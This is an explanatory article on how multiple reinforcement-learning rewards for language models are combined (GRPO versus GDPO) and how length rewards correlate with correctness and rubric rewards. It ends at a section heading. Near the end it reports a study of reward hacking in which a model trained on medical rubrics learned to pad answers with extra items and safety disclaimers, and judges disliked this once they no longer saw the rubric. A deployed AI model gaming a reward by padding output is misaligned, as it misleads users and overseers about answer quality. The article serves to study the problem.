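# Correlation between length rewards and correctness, instruction-following and rubric rewards in language model training

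## How several rewards become one training signal

Reinforcement learning is a late stage in training a large language model. The model writes responses to a prompt, a program or a second model gives each response a score, called a reward, and the training algorithm makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers often use several rewards at once, for instance one for a correct answer and another for a short one. The algorithm needs a single number per response, so developers usually add the rewards together.

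The rewards in such a sum are rarely independent. If the correct answers to a problem tend to be long, a reward for correctness and a reward for brevity work against each other on that problem, and the developer's weights no longer describe well how much each reward influences the model. In 2026, researchers at NVIDIA, Meituan, the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and elsewhere studied how training algorithms combine rewards and proposed changes.

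### Learning from sampled responses

A language model picks each token (a word or a piece of a word) at random from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can yield a different response every time. A rollout is one response that the model produces during training, and a group is all the rollouts for one prompt. Groups are fairly small. DeepSeek sampled 64 rollouts per prompt in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) and 16 in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

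For each rollout, training needs a number that fixes whether the rollout becomes more or less likely, and how strongly. This number is the advantage. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of an online book on training with human feedback, builds the whole family of algorithms on one line, which for a complete response reads

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; A \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

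Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the rollout, $\theta$ the model's parameters and $A$ the advantage. The gradient on the right is the direction in which to move the parameters to make $y$ more likely. A positive advantage moves them in that direction, and a negative one moves them in the opposite direction. Five rewards can affect the update from a rollout only through $A$. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) call the corresponding factor the gradient coefficient in their survey, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, and use it to compare methods that otherwise look quite different.

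### What the rewards measure

Mathematics has the simplest reward. DeepSeek had its model put the final answer in a box so that a rule could find it and compare it with the known solution. If the problem is 17 × 24, a response that boxes 408 earns 1, and one that boxes 406 earns 0 even if its working is sensible.

For code, the grader runs the program against test cases. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), NVIDIA's work on training with several rewards, sets the reward to the share of tests passed, so a program that passes 7 out of 10 gets 0.7. *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) gives its main correctness reward only if every test passes, so the same program would get 0 from it. Both the mathematics reward and the code reward count as correctness rewards.

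The IFEval reward is named after the benchmark introduced in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023). The benchmark uses 25 kinds of instruction that a short program can check, such as using no commas or wrapping the whole output in JSON, a structured data format. If the prompt forbids commas and the response contains one, the reward is 0. Several of the 25 kinds concern length, including the paper's example "write in more than 400 words", so a reward for brevity can affect whether a model obeys them.

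Open-ended questions need a judge. A rubric is a list of criteria written for one prompt, and a judging model decides which of them a response meets. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, define the reward as a weighted share,

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

where $c_j$ is 1 if the judge finds criterion $j$ satisfied and 0 if not. Their weights are 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for a pitfall that the response should avoid. Take a medical question with one criterion of each sort. A response that names the right drug, mentions an alternative and avoids the dangerous advice, but leaves out the dose (an important criterion), earns 2.2/2.9, or 0.76. If it names the wrong drug and gets everything else right, it still earns 0.66.

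Meituan uses a harsher rule, which sets the whole rubric reward to 0 when a response fails any essential criterion (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *Multi-Objective and Mixed-Reward Reinforcement Learning via Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization*). Under either rule, the reward depends on the judge's verdicts, which can be wrong. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) compared one cheap judge, GPT-4o-mini, with the majority vote of three much stronger models. The two agreed on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of scientific ones.

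A preference score comes from a reward model rather than a list of requirements. The reward model is a network trained on pairs of responses to predict which one people would prefer. If two condolence letters both meet every explicit requirement, the warmer one might score 0.7 and the stiffer one 0.5. The preferences used for training can also come from a model. DeepSeek built 66,000 training pairs by having another of its models compare responses. It kept the two responses in a pair similar in length across the dataset so that the reward model wouldn't just learn to give long responses higher scores.

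That leaves the length reward, which is higher for shorter responses. Liu and colleagues use a hard limit:

$$r_{\text{length}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the response has at most 4,000 tokens} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A response of 300 tokens and one of 3,900 earn the same, and token 4,001 costs everything. Bai and colleagues use a soft penalty instead. For each prompt they take a reference length, the average length of the successful answers that the model gave before this training began. A response below the reference earns 1. Beyond it the reward falls with a quadratic penalty, and never goes below 0. One curve of that shape is

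$$r_{\text{length}} = \max\!\left(0,\; 1 - \left(\frac{L - L_0}{L_0}\right)^2\right) \quad \text{for } L > L_0$$

With a reference length $L_0$ of 4,000 tokens, a response of 4,400 tokens gets a reward of 0.99, one of 6,000 gets 0.75, and one of 8,000 gets 0. The soft version also adapts to the prompt, since a hard problem that needs 10,000 tokens gets a matching reference length.

A single prompt rarely uses all of these rewards. In Meituan's training run, the reward combines correctness and length for mathematics and code prompts, IFEval and a rubric for instruction-following prompts, and length, a rubric and a preference score for writing prompts.

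### GRPO: add first, then normalize

DeepSeek introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, in *DeepSeekMath*. It gets the advantage by comparing a rollout with the others in its group. With several rewards, the common practice is to add them and then treat the total as if it were one reward. If rollout $j$ in a group of $G$ receives rewards $r_{1,j}$ to $r_{n,j}$,

$$R_j = r_{1,j} + \dots + r_{n,j}, \qquad A_j = \frac{R_j - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

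Subtracting the mean compares each rollout only with others for the same prompt, so a rollout with an above-average total gets a positive advantage even if the prompt is so hard that all the totals are low. Dividing by the standard deviation gives every group's advantages about the same spread. Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage. *DeepSeek-R1* used this method with equally weighted correctness and format rewards, and later added a reward for sticking to one language.

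One problem with adding rewards together is that their scales can differ. In a tool-calling task that Liu and colleagues study, where the model has to call outside software, the correctness reward runs from −3 to 3 and the format reward from 0 to 1, so the total mostly tracks the correctness reward. Bai and colleagues show that, after standardization, GRPO implicitly weights each reward in proportion to its standard deviation within the group.

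### GDPO: normalize first, then add

Liu and colleagues' alternative, GDPO, reverses the order. It has three steps. First it centres and scales each reward $k$ separately within the group:

$$A_{k,j} = \frac{r_{k,j} - \text{mean}(r_{k,1},\dots,r_{k,G})}{\text{std}(r_{k,1},\dots,r_{k,G})}$$

Then it adds the results, with a weight $w_k$ for each reward if some matter more than others:

$$S_j = w_1 A_{1,j} + \dots + w_n A_{n,j}$$

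Finally, it subtracts the mean of $S$ over the batch (all rollouts for all prompts in the current training step) and divides by the batch's standard deviation. Since $S$ already averages to zero in every group, this just divides all the advantages in the batch by the same number. The step is meant to stop the advantages from growing as developers add rewards, and Liu and colleagues report that some runs failed to converge without it.

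If every rollout in the group earns the same score on one reward, that reward's standard deviation is zero, and normalizing it would divide zero by zero. Implementations add a small constant to the denominator, so the result is zero and the reward contributes nothing. *Decomposer* (2026), a work on turning music into programs, includes this constant in its formula.

Liu and colleagues illustrate the difference with two rollouts and two rewards, each 0 or 1. If the first rollout earns neither reward and the second earns one, the totals are (0, 1), with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.7071, so GRPO's advantages are (−0.7071, 0.7071). If the second rollout instead earns both, the totals are (0, 2). The mean and standard deviation also double, so the advantages are the same even though the second rollout earned twice the reward.

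Under GDPO the first case gives ±0.7071 from the reward that differs and 0 from the one that doesn't. In the second case both rewards give ±0.7071, and the sum is (−1.4142, 1.4142), twice as large. (The odd-looking 0.7071 comes from a convention. These figures divide the squared deviations by $G-1$ when computing the standard deviation; dividing by $G$ gives ±1 and ±2. *OR Else* (2026), a work on a different part of the training objective, lists this convention among the things on which a group-relative advantage depends.)

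The example slightly overstates GRPO's problem because it has only two rollouts. Any two different totals then normalize to ±0.7071, so the size of the gap is lost. *BalCapRL* (2026), a work on image captioning, assumes at least three rollouts because normalization is trivial with fewer. But its argument also shows that part of the problem remains in larger groups. GRPO uses only the weighted sum of the rewards, so two rollouts in the same group with the same total get the same advantage, no matter which rewards make it up.

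The evidence that this matters in practice is uneven. On the tool-calling task, Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model five times with each method, and average accuracy was 30.18% with GRPO and 32.81% with GDPO. They also tried a simpler fix, keeping GRPO's sum but dropping the division by the standard deviation. This distinguishes (0, 1) from (0, 2), but the resulting models never produced the required format. Liu and colleagues also report gains from GDPO in mathematics with a length limit. Hu and colleagues compared both methods on code with seven rewards and four model sizes. The average scores were within 0.2 points of each other in the three smaller models, and GDPO was ahead by 1.6 points in the largest.

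### Covariance and correlation in one group

The table below uses invented scores for a larger group of four responses to a mathematics problem. The correctness reward is 0 or 1, and the length reward applies the hard limit of 4,000 tokens. The standard deviation again uses $G-1$, and the last column shows values before GDPO's batch step.

| Rollout | Tokens | Correctness | Length reward | Total | GRPO advantage | GDPO sum |
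|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6,000 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.50 | −0.37 |
| B | 5,000 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.50 | −0.37 |
| C | 3,000 | 1 | 1 | 2 | +1.50 | +1.37 |
| D | 2,000 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −0.50 | −0.63 |

GRPO gives the long correct answers the same negative advantage as the short wrong one. GDPO gives the wrong answer a more negative advantage than the long correct ones, because wrong answers are rarer than long ones in a group where most rollouts are correct. Two correct answers still get a negative advantage under GDPO.

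To say how the two rewards are related here, take each rollout's deviation from the group mean on both rewards and multiply the two. If the products are mostly positive, the rewards rise and fall together. Their sum, divided by $G-1$, is the covariance. Writing $c$ for correctness and $\ell$ for the length reward,

$$\text{Cov}(c,\ell) = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j=1}^{G} (c_j - \bar c)(\ell_j - \bar \ell)$$

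The mean correctness is 0.75 and the mean length reward is 0.5. Rollouts A and B each contribute 0.25 × (−0.5) = −0.125. Rollout C contributes +0.125, and D, which is wrong and short, contributes −0.75 × 0.5 = −0.375. These products add up to −0.5, and dividing by 3, one less than the number of rollouts, gives a covariance of −0.167.

That figure is hard to interpret alone, because it depends on the units. Hu and colleagues give an example, also with four rollouts, in which two rewards that track each other almost perfectly have a covariance of 0.1707, while two that are barely related have a slightly larger one, 0.1728, just because one of them varies over a much wider range. The Pearson correlation removes the units by dividing by both standard deviations:

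$$\rho = \frac{\text{Cov}(c,\ell)}{\sigma_c\,\sigma_\ell}$$

The correlation coefficient lies between −1 and 1, and 0 means no linear relation. It is 0.98 and 0.11 for Hu and colleagues' two pairs. For the group in the table it is −0.167/(0.5 × 0.577), or −0.58, so in that group earning the length reward is associated with being wrong.

In the same group, the correlation between correctness and token count is +0.73, meaning that longer responses are more often right. The correlation between correctness and the length reward is negative because the reward falls as length rises. The two correlations also differ in size because neither kind of length reward is linear in length. With the soft penalty above and a reference length of 4,000 tokens, the correlation between correctness and the length reward is −0.44.

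### Within a prompt and across prompts

These figures are all within-group correlations, computed over rollouts of the same prompt. Pooling rollouts from many prompts may give a very different correlation.

A second, harder problem has four rollouts of 16,000, 15,000, 14,000 and 13,000 tokens, and only the longest is correct. The correlation between token count and correctness is +0.77 for this problem, close to the +0.73 for the first, but it is −0.32 when all eight rollouts are pooled. Hard problems draw long responses and have low success rates, and that difference between prompts outweighs the pattern within each prompt. Someone who saw only the pooled figure might conclude that long responses are worse, even though longer responses are more likely to be correct within each problem.

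The within-group correlation is the relevant one for training, because GRPO and GDPO both subtract the group's mean, which removes any difference in difficulty between prompts. An estimate of this correlation from a single group of 4 or even 16 rollouts is noisy, so measurements need to average over many groups.

The correlation between two rewards is undefined when either one is constant across a prompt's rollouts. Every rollout of the harder problem exceeds 4,000 tokens, so the hard-limit length reward is always 0 and has no defined correlation with the other rewards. Hu and colleagues set undefined correlations to zero in their calculations. The consequences are more serious when correctness is the constant reward. If every rollout for a prompt is wrong, any difference in total reward comes from length, and the update trains the model to give shorter wrong answers. Liu and colleagues and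 Bai and colleagues both restrict the length reward for failed responses, in somewhat different ways.

Normalizing each reward separately, as GDPO does, does not remove the correlation between them. Liu and colleagues mention a group of three responses in which one reward is (1, 1, 0) and the other is (0, 0, 1). GRPO's advantages are zero because all the totals are 1. With equal weights, GDPO's advantages are also zero, although the paper says they would not be. The first reward normalizes to (0.58, 0.58, −1.15) and the second to (−0.58, −0.58, 1.15), and the two cancel because their correlation is −1.

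In the two-rollout example with totals of 0 and 2, the correlation between the rewards is +1, and GDPO doubles the advantage. Doubling seems right if the rewards measure separate merits and much less so if they measure the same merit twice, but GDPO uses the same formula in both cases.

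## Length and correctness in mathematics and code

In the invented group of four rollouts above, the length reward had a correlation of −0.58 with correctness, because the long answers were right and a short one was wrong. But when reasoning models write out long working before they answer, their wrong answers to a given problem tend to be longer than their right ones, so rewards for brevity and correctness often go to the same rollouts.

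Length is correlated with correctness for three reasons, which published figures often combine. Hard problems lead to answers that are both long and wrong. On any given problem, an attempt that has gone wrong tends to be longer, sometimes continuing until it reaches the token limit (the maximum length the developer allows). A limit that is too low also cuts off reasoning that would have reached the right answer. Difficulty differs only between prompts, so it doesn't affect the advantage, which compares rollouts of the same prompt. The other two effects vary among those rollouts, so they do affect it.

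### Hard problems draw long answers

In *Between Underthinking and Overthinking*, Su, Healey and colleagues (2025) sampled ten responses per question from two reasoning models with 1.5 billion parameters, DeepSeek-R1-Distill and DeepScaleR. The questions came from GSM8K (school word problems) and MATH (competition problems). On MATH, wrong answers averaged more than 6,000 tokens and right ones fewer than 3,000. The correlation between length and accuracy was −0.72 for R1-Distill and −0.68 for DeepScaleR. On GSM8K, it was −0.16 and −0.53 respectively. All four correlations were calculated across questions, so they include the effect of question difficulty.

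The same work also shows that harder questions get longer answers even when all the answers are correct. On MATH questions that DeepScaleR got right all ten times, its answers averaged 1,691 tokens when R1-Distill also got all ten right and 2,833 when R1-Distill failed at least once. However, *Performative Thinking?* (2025) finds some link between difficulty and length on problems close to the training data and none on problems with a different structure.

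*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) plots the lengths of right and wrong answers from a range of models on six mathematics benchmarks. Longer answers were more likely to be wrong, especially beyond 10,000 tokens. These histograms, too, pool answers to easy and hard problems, so they don't show how much of the trend would hold within a single problem.

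In principle, none of it has to. The table below gives invented results for ten rollouts on an easy problem and ten on a hard one.

| Problem | Tokens | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1,000 | 3 | 0 |
| Easy | 2,000 | 3 | 1 |
| Easy | 3,000 | 3 | 0 |
| Hard | 9,000 | 0 | 3 |
| Hard | 10,000 | 1 | 3 |
| Hard | 11,000 | 0 | 3 |

Right and wrong answers both average 2,000 tokens on the easy problem and 10,000 on the hard one, so the correlation between length and correctness is zero within each problem's group of rollouts. When all twenty rollouts are pooled, the correlation is −0.79.

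A length reward with the hard limit of 4,000 tokens gives 1 to every rollout on the easy problem and 0 to every rollout on the hard one. Its pooled correlation with correctness is +0.80, but it has no effect on the advantages under GRPO or GDPO because it is constant within each group.

This worry applies in practice to coding agents, which are language models with software that lets them read files, edit them and run tests. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) analysed 9,374 runs by 19 agents on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real bugs in open-source Python projects. Across different bugs, an agent's failed runs tended to be longer than its successful ones, but among runs on the same bug, the failed runs were shorter.

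The reversal doesn't carry over directly to training, because training compares rollouts of one model, while the runs on each bug came from different agents. The more successful agents gathered more context before editing and put more effort into testing, which takes extra steps. Still, someone estimating a training correlation from the pooled figures alone would not have known that the sign depended on which runs were compared.

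### Right and wrong answers to the same problem

In *ShorterBetter*, Yi, Wang and Li (2025) controlled for difficulty by comparing answers to the same question. They chose 150 problems, 30 from each of five mathematics collections, and sampled ten responses per problem from each of two distilled models, which are smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. They dropped problems on which all ten responses were right or all ten were wrong, since these offer no comparison between right and wrong answers. On the remaining problems, wrong answers were longer than right ones by an average of 5,541 tokens for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 5,910 for the 7-billion-parameter model.

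A gap in tokens is not yet a correlation, but the conversion is exact for any one group:

$$\rho(c, L) = \frac{\bar L_{\text{right}} - \bar L_{\text{wrong}}}{\sigma_L}\,\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

Here $p$ is the share of correct rollouts and $\sigma_L$ is the standard deviation of length in the group, this time calculated by dividing by $G$. If the gap is 5,541 tokens, half the rollouts are correct and the standard deviation is 5,000 tokens (an assumed figure), the correlation between length and correctness is −0.55. If only one rollout in 16 is correct and the other figures stay the same, it is −0.27. The correlation between the length reward and correctness has the opposite sign.

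Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling*, used much larger samples and included code. They drew 100 responses per question from reasoning models and 256 from ordinary ones. For each question, they took the difference in mean length between right and wrong answers, then averaged those differences over the dataset. Like Yi and colleagues, they left out questions where the responses were all right or all wrong. Their four tasks were MATH, the AIME mathematics competition, graduate science questions, and programming problems from LiveCodeBench. For reasoning models, wrong answers were longer than right ones, and the gap was widest on AIME.

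Ordinary models had no stable gap, and their differences were small on all four tasks, except for Llama-3.1-8B on AIME. The link between length and correctness therefore seems to come with long reasoning, and a developer who trains a model with short answers can't assume it holds.

The correlation between length and correctness also varies with the difficulty of the problem. When Wang, Zhu and colleagues sorted the responses to each MATH question into five bins by length, short answers had a clear advantage only at the highest of the five difficulty levels. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) likewise finds that, among answers to the same question, shorter ones are more often right for most models, with a stronger effect on harder mathematics. For Claude 3.7, the correlation was not significant across a full set of science questions but did appear among the hardest ones.

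Su and colleagues also compared responses to the same question, and found a less one-sided pattern than in their correlations between questions. They ranked the ten responses to each question by length and computed the accuracy at each rank. Each rank contains one response to every question, so differences in question difficulty don't affect the comparison. For R1-Distill, accuracy was highest at the second-shortest response on MATH and the fourth-shortest on GSM8K. For DeepScaleR, it was highest at the shortest response on MATH and the second-shortest on GSM8K. Accuracy fell beyond those points. The shortest response can therefore be too short even where the overall trend favours brevity, which a single correlation coefficient would not show.

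### Why failing attempts run on

Yi and colleagues print a transcript of a model working on a problem about two dog walkers, where it has to find a number $x$, given that $x \neq 0$. The model keeps getting $x = 0$. Each time, it reinterprets the question and starts again, trying the ratio of total pay, then pay per dog, then the ratio the other way around. If it had read the question correctly at the start, it would have had no reason to write any of this. In another transcript, with a budget of 16,000 tokens, the text breaks down into fragments and repetitions of the word "Wait".

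*Re²* (2026) gives the same explanation from a larger sample of 128 responses per problem. Longer responses were less accurate, both across the dataset and within individual problems. *Re²* compared long and short answers to the same problem and found that the long ones resulted from an early mistake, such as choosing the wrong approach, from which the model rarely recovered however many more tokens it wrote.

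If that is right, length itself should have little effect on correctness. Wang and Reid (2026) tested this in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* They sampled each of 25 models repeatedly on the same question and paired a short answer with one at least 1.5 times as long that followed the same plan. In the raw samples from one model, Qwen3-4B, length and accuracy had a correlation of −0.25. The relationship nearly disappeared when the plan was held fixed. Across 13 independently trained reasoning models on MATH problems, the longer answer in a pair was correct only half a percentage point less often than the shorter one.

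The distilled DeepSeek-R1 models, which had large gaps in Yi and colleagues' data, did 1.9 points better with the longer answer. The two findings are compatible because pairing by plan excludes attempts that switch from one plan to another.

The raw relationship between length and correctness is the relevant one for the within-group correlation, because GRPO compares all rollouts for a prompt, whatever plan each one follows, and a length reward counts tokens regardless of what they do. But Wang and Reid's result weakens the inference that shortening an answer makes it more likely to be right.

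### Answers that hit the token limit

A token limit can itself create a correlation between length and correctness. Suppose four rollouts for a problem would need 3,000, 4,000, 7,000 and 9,000 tokens to finish, and only the shortest would be wrong. Without a limit, the correlation between length and correctness is +0.67. With a limit of 6,000 tokens, the two longest rollouts stop before they reach an answer and score 0 for correctness. The recorded lengths are now 3,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 6,000, only the second rollout is correct, and the correlation is −0.33. The limit therefore makes a reward for short rollouts correlate positively with correctness instead of negatively, even though the two rollouts that now score worst on both would have been correct if they had finished.

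Truncation must explain some of the gap in the studies above. Su and colleagues capped responses at about 8,000 tokens, and wrong answers on MATH averaged over 6,000, which suggests that many of them came close to the cap. But truncation doesn't explain the whole gap. Hochlehnert and colleagues allowed about 32,000 tokens and found that answers near the limit were almost always wrong. Among answers that finished well short of the limit, the longer ones were still wrong more often. Lower limits also reduced accuracy in their tests.

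A small coding test in *Breaking the Space Barrier and its Application to Language Model Inference* (2026) shows how strongly truncation can affect the correlation between length and correctness. Qwen3.5-4B answered 20 easy and medium LiveCodeBench problems with a limit of 16,384 tokens. All five answers that finished within the limit passed their tests, but only one of the 15 that hit it did. The model answered each problem once, so the test compares answers to different problems, and the sample is small.

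Difficulty and truncation can also lower accuracy together. *Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces* (2026) tested whether models could tell if a program has a given property. Accuracy on some tasks dropped sharply for programs of 201 to 400 lines, because the reasoning used up the output budget before the model gave a verdict. Such truncation adds to the within-group correlation only if it affects some of a prompt's rollouts but not all of them.

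Two studies measured how accuracy changes when a model's reasoning is cut short. In *Does More Thinking Pay Off?*, Huang, Pang and colleagues (2026) truncated the reasoning of four models on 866 coding tasks and had Qwen3-32B write a program from what remained. Keeping only the first half caused no statistically significant loss of accuracy. With Qwen3-32B's own reasoning on the HumanEval Pro benchmark, accuracy fell from 76.8% with the full text to 74.2% with half and 72.0% with a quarter. Wang, Zhu and colleagues also stopped reasoning early and asked for an answer, but on other tasks. Accuracy collapsed towards that of ordinary models as they cut more.

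The tasks probably explain part of the disagreement, since the HumanEval Pro problems require short functions and Qwen3-32B used a median of about 3,300 reasoning tokens on them. In both experiments, the model could still write an answer. A training rollout that reaches the limit usually has no answer, so it can lose the whole correctness reward even when its reasoning was already enough to solve the problem.

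### Measurements from 2026

Much of the within-question evidence is from 2025 and comes from small distilled models that are not strong by current standards. Newer work on mathematics, including *Re²* and *To Think or Not to Think* (2026), broadly agrees with it. *To Think or Not to Think* measured each response's length relative to the correct responses to the same question. On questions that the model solved only some of the time, accuracy was highest at or just below the average length of a correct response and fell as responses got shorter or longer. On easy questions accuracy was high at almost any length, and on the hardest it was low at any length.

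The relationship between length and accuracy varies by model. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) pooled each model's answers to 500 MATH problems and divided them into ten equal groups by length. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy was 93.3% in its best group and 44.4% in the group with the longest answers. Qwen3-30B-Thinking's accuracy was still 84.4% in its longest group, a few points below its peak. Pooling across problems tends to exaggerate the trend, so Qwen's nearly flat curve suggests that accuracy depends only weakly on length in some models, though an opposite trend within problems could also flatten the curve.

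For code, the 2026 evidence is less direct. Yin, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Patterns for Efficient AI Coding*, collected reasoning from two DeepSeek models on four kinds of coding task and sorted it into valid and invalid. Judging models labeled the reasoning by whether it was coherent, and people settled the unclear cases. A program can pass its tests after incoherent reasoning, so this isn't quite a comparison of right and wrong answers. The invalid reasoning contained repeated redesign and recall of facts that led nowhere, much like the runaway attempts in mathematics. Stopping a model when such patterns appeared cut its token use substantially and lowered accuracy only slightly, which would be expected if many of those attempts were failing anyway.

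In *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 translated material on logic into a formal language, and the median failed attempt used four to six times as much reasoning as the median successful one. This comparison pools items of different difficulty, so the harder items may account for much of the gap.

Huang and colleagues also compared models and found that those with longer typical reasoning were not reliably more accurate on code. That comparison has little bearing on rollouts of a single model, so the most direct evidence for code remains the LiveCodeBench gap that Wang, Zhu and colleagues measured in 2025. It is reasonable to expect a gap of the same sign in newer reasoning models, but these studies don't establish how large it would be.

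### When the correlation changes sign

The natural correlation between the length reward and correctness is positive when the longer rollouts for a prompt are the ones that fail. This is usual for a reasoning model on a problem it solves some of the time, particularly if some rollouts hit the token limit. The correlation is negative when the shorter rollouts leave out something they needed, which is most likely with models that write little. In Wang and Reid's pairs, the longer of two Mistral-7B answers to a GSM8K problem was correct 7.9 percentage points more often.

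As training shortens a model's responses, the correlation between a reward for brevity and correctness can change from positive to negative, even on the same problem. Suppose the model's accuracy on a problem is 20% when it writes 1,000 tokens, 80% at 3,000 and 40% at 9,000. These numbers are invented, but they follow the hump-shaped curve in *To Think or Not to Think*. At the start of training, half the rollouts have 3,000 tokens and half have 9,000, so a reward that is higher for the shorter ones has a correlation of +0.41 with correctness. Training with that reward then shortens the responses until half have 1,000 tokens and half have 3,000, and the correlation falls to −0.60.

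Correctness alone can also move the lengths. Suppose an update multiplies the probability of each response by $e^{\eta A}$, with a small step size $\eta$, and rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. The average length then changes at the rate

$$\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}[L]}{d\eta} = \text{Cov}(A, L)$$

Real updates only approximate this, because all responses share the same parameters. If correctness is the only reward, response lengths move towards those of correct answers, whether these are longer or shorter than wrong ones. This tends to weaken the correlation between length and correctness that caused the change.

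Responses have grown longer in some training runs and shorter in others. DeepSeek saw responses lengthen steadily while training R1-Zero, which would be consistent with longer answers being correct more often at that stage. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) trained models on code, and the median response became shorter. Early rollouts were long and repetitive, and some reached the token limit before producing an answer. Shorter responses may have helped simply because they finished, but the paper did not count how many rollouts the limit cut off. If finishing is the reason, the positive correlation between brevity and correctness should weaken as truncation becomes rare.

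The length gap between correct and incorrect responses can also widen. In a single run of a 4-billion-parameter model reported in *Residual Advantage* (2026), correct responses stayed below about 4,000 tokens on average, while incorrect ones rose to between 9,000 and 12,000, close to the limit. The reward penalized length only in correct responses, so incorrect responses could grow longer without penalty.

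Curves like these can mislead because they average over prompts. *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Human-Inspired Reward Shaping* (2026) points out that as a model improves, it begins to solve hard problems, and its long answers to them then count toward the average for correct responses instead of the average for incorrect ones. The average length of correct responses can therefore rise even if the model's answers to every problem are getting shorter. Prompts also drop out of the within-group correlation once every rollout is correct, and others enter it when the model first solves them. The correlation can therefore change sign between two stages of training partly because it is computed on different problems.

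## Length, rubric scores, preference scores and instruction following

In open-ended tasks such as medical advice or writing, the longer of two responses to a prompt tends to score higher, the reverse of the usual pattern for reasoning models in mathematics. A length reward therefore tends to correlate negatively with a rubric reward or a preference score. Its correlation with the IFEval reward has no typical sign and can be positive or negative, depending on the instruction that the program checks.

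### Criteria that more text can satisfy

Most rubric criteria describe something the response should contain. Mahmoud and colleagues call these presence-based. Their medical rubrics, for example, reward listing at least three symptoms and advising the user to see a doctor. A response meets an absence-based criterion by avoiding a fault, such as a medically incorrect statement. Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model sort 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts. Presence-based criteria carried 90.2% of the total weight, and absence-based criteria carried 8.6%.

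A simple model shows why the distinction matters for length. Suppose each sentence has a probability $p$ of supplying the required item and a probability $q$ of committing the forbidden fault, independently of the other sentences. After $n$ sentences,

$$P(\text{item present}) = 1-(1-p)^n, \qquad P(\text{no fault}) = (1-q)^n$$

If $p$ is 5% and $q$ is 1%, going from 20 sentences to 40 raises the first probability from 64% to 87% and lowers the second from 82% to 67%. With the weights that Mahmoud and colleagues found, the expected rubric reward rises by about 0.19, because absence-based criteria carry little weight. Real writers put the most important items first, so the benefit of extra text should level off sooner than this calculation implies.

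A rubric criterion can affect the advantage only if the rollouts in a group differ on it. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning*, Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) discard every criterion that all rollouts for a prompt meet or all fail. They expect the remaining criteria to favour longer reasoning, so they add a length reward that falls linearly with the number of tokens.

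### How length and rubric scores grew together

Mahmoud and colleagues measured the link between response length and rubric scores in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model that they trained with GRPO on medical prompts, using rubric rewards. They compared responses to 500 prompts at each of eight checkpoints (versions of the model saved during training). The average response grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Meanwhile, the satisfaction rate for presence-based criteria rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, and the rate for absence-based criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

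To remove differences in difficulty between prompts, they subtracted each prompt's average length and average score over the eight checkpoints from the individual values before calculating the correlations.

| Type of criterion | Share of rubric weight | Correlation with length |
|---|---|---|
| States a specific fact | 49.4% | +0.374 |
| Lists several items | 17.9% | +0.323 |
| Mentions a topic | 3.3% | +0.296 |
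| Includes a safety disclaimer | 8.4% | +0.421 |
| Has a given style | 11.3% | +0.113 |
| **All presence-based** | 90.2% | +0.525 |
| Contains no errors | 3.6% | +0.068 |
| Avoids forbidden content | 5.0% | −0.087 |
| **All absence-based** | 8.6% | −0.005 |
| **Whole rubric** | 100% | +0.512 |

Safety disclaimers have the strongest link to length of any type, plausibly because a model can append one to almost any medical answer. The figure for absence-based criteria is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The sentence model above predicts a negative figure, but only the criteria on forbidden content lean negative. Perhaps the judge overlooks some faults in long responses.

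These correlations compare responses to one prompt from different stages of training, whereas GRPO's advantage compares rollouts from the same stage. Two quantities that both rise during training will correlate across stages even if they are unrelated within each stage, much as pooling easy and hard problems can create a correlation that is absent within each problem. The +0.525 is good evidence that responses get longer as training on these rubrics proceeds, but much weaker evidence about whether the longer of two rollouts from the same group gets a higher reward.

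Much of the added text was unwelcome. When given the rubric, three strong judging models preferred the trained model's response on 85.8% of prompts, but without it they preferred the original model's response on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's responses scored 1.07 points higher than the original's for completeness and 2.91 points lower for conciseness.

The pattern was weaker on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with physician-written rubrics that was not used in training. Responses on HealthBench grew from 2,067 to 3,444 characters. Presence-based criteria carry 76.1% of its weight and absence-based ones 22.5%. Mahmoud and colleagues calculated the correlations using the number of factual claims in a response instead of its length. The correlation was +0.166 for presence-based criteria and +0.020, again not significant, for absence-based ones. On their own rubrics,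 the corresponding figures were +0.439 and +0.004.

Mahmoud and colleagues say that none of this establishes causation. They did not reweight the criteria or add penalties to test whether length would stop growing.

### Length as cause or by-product

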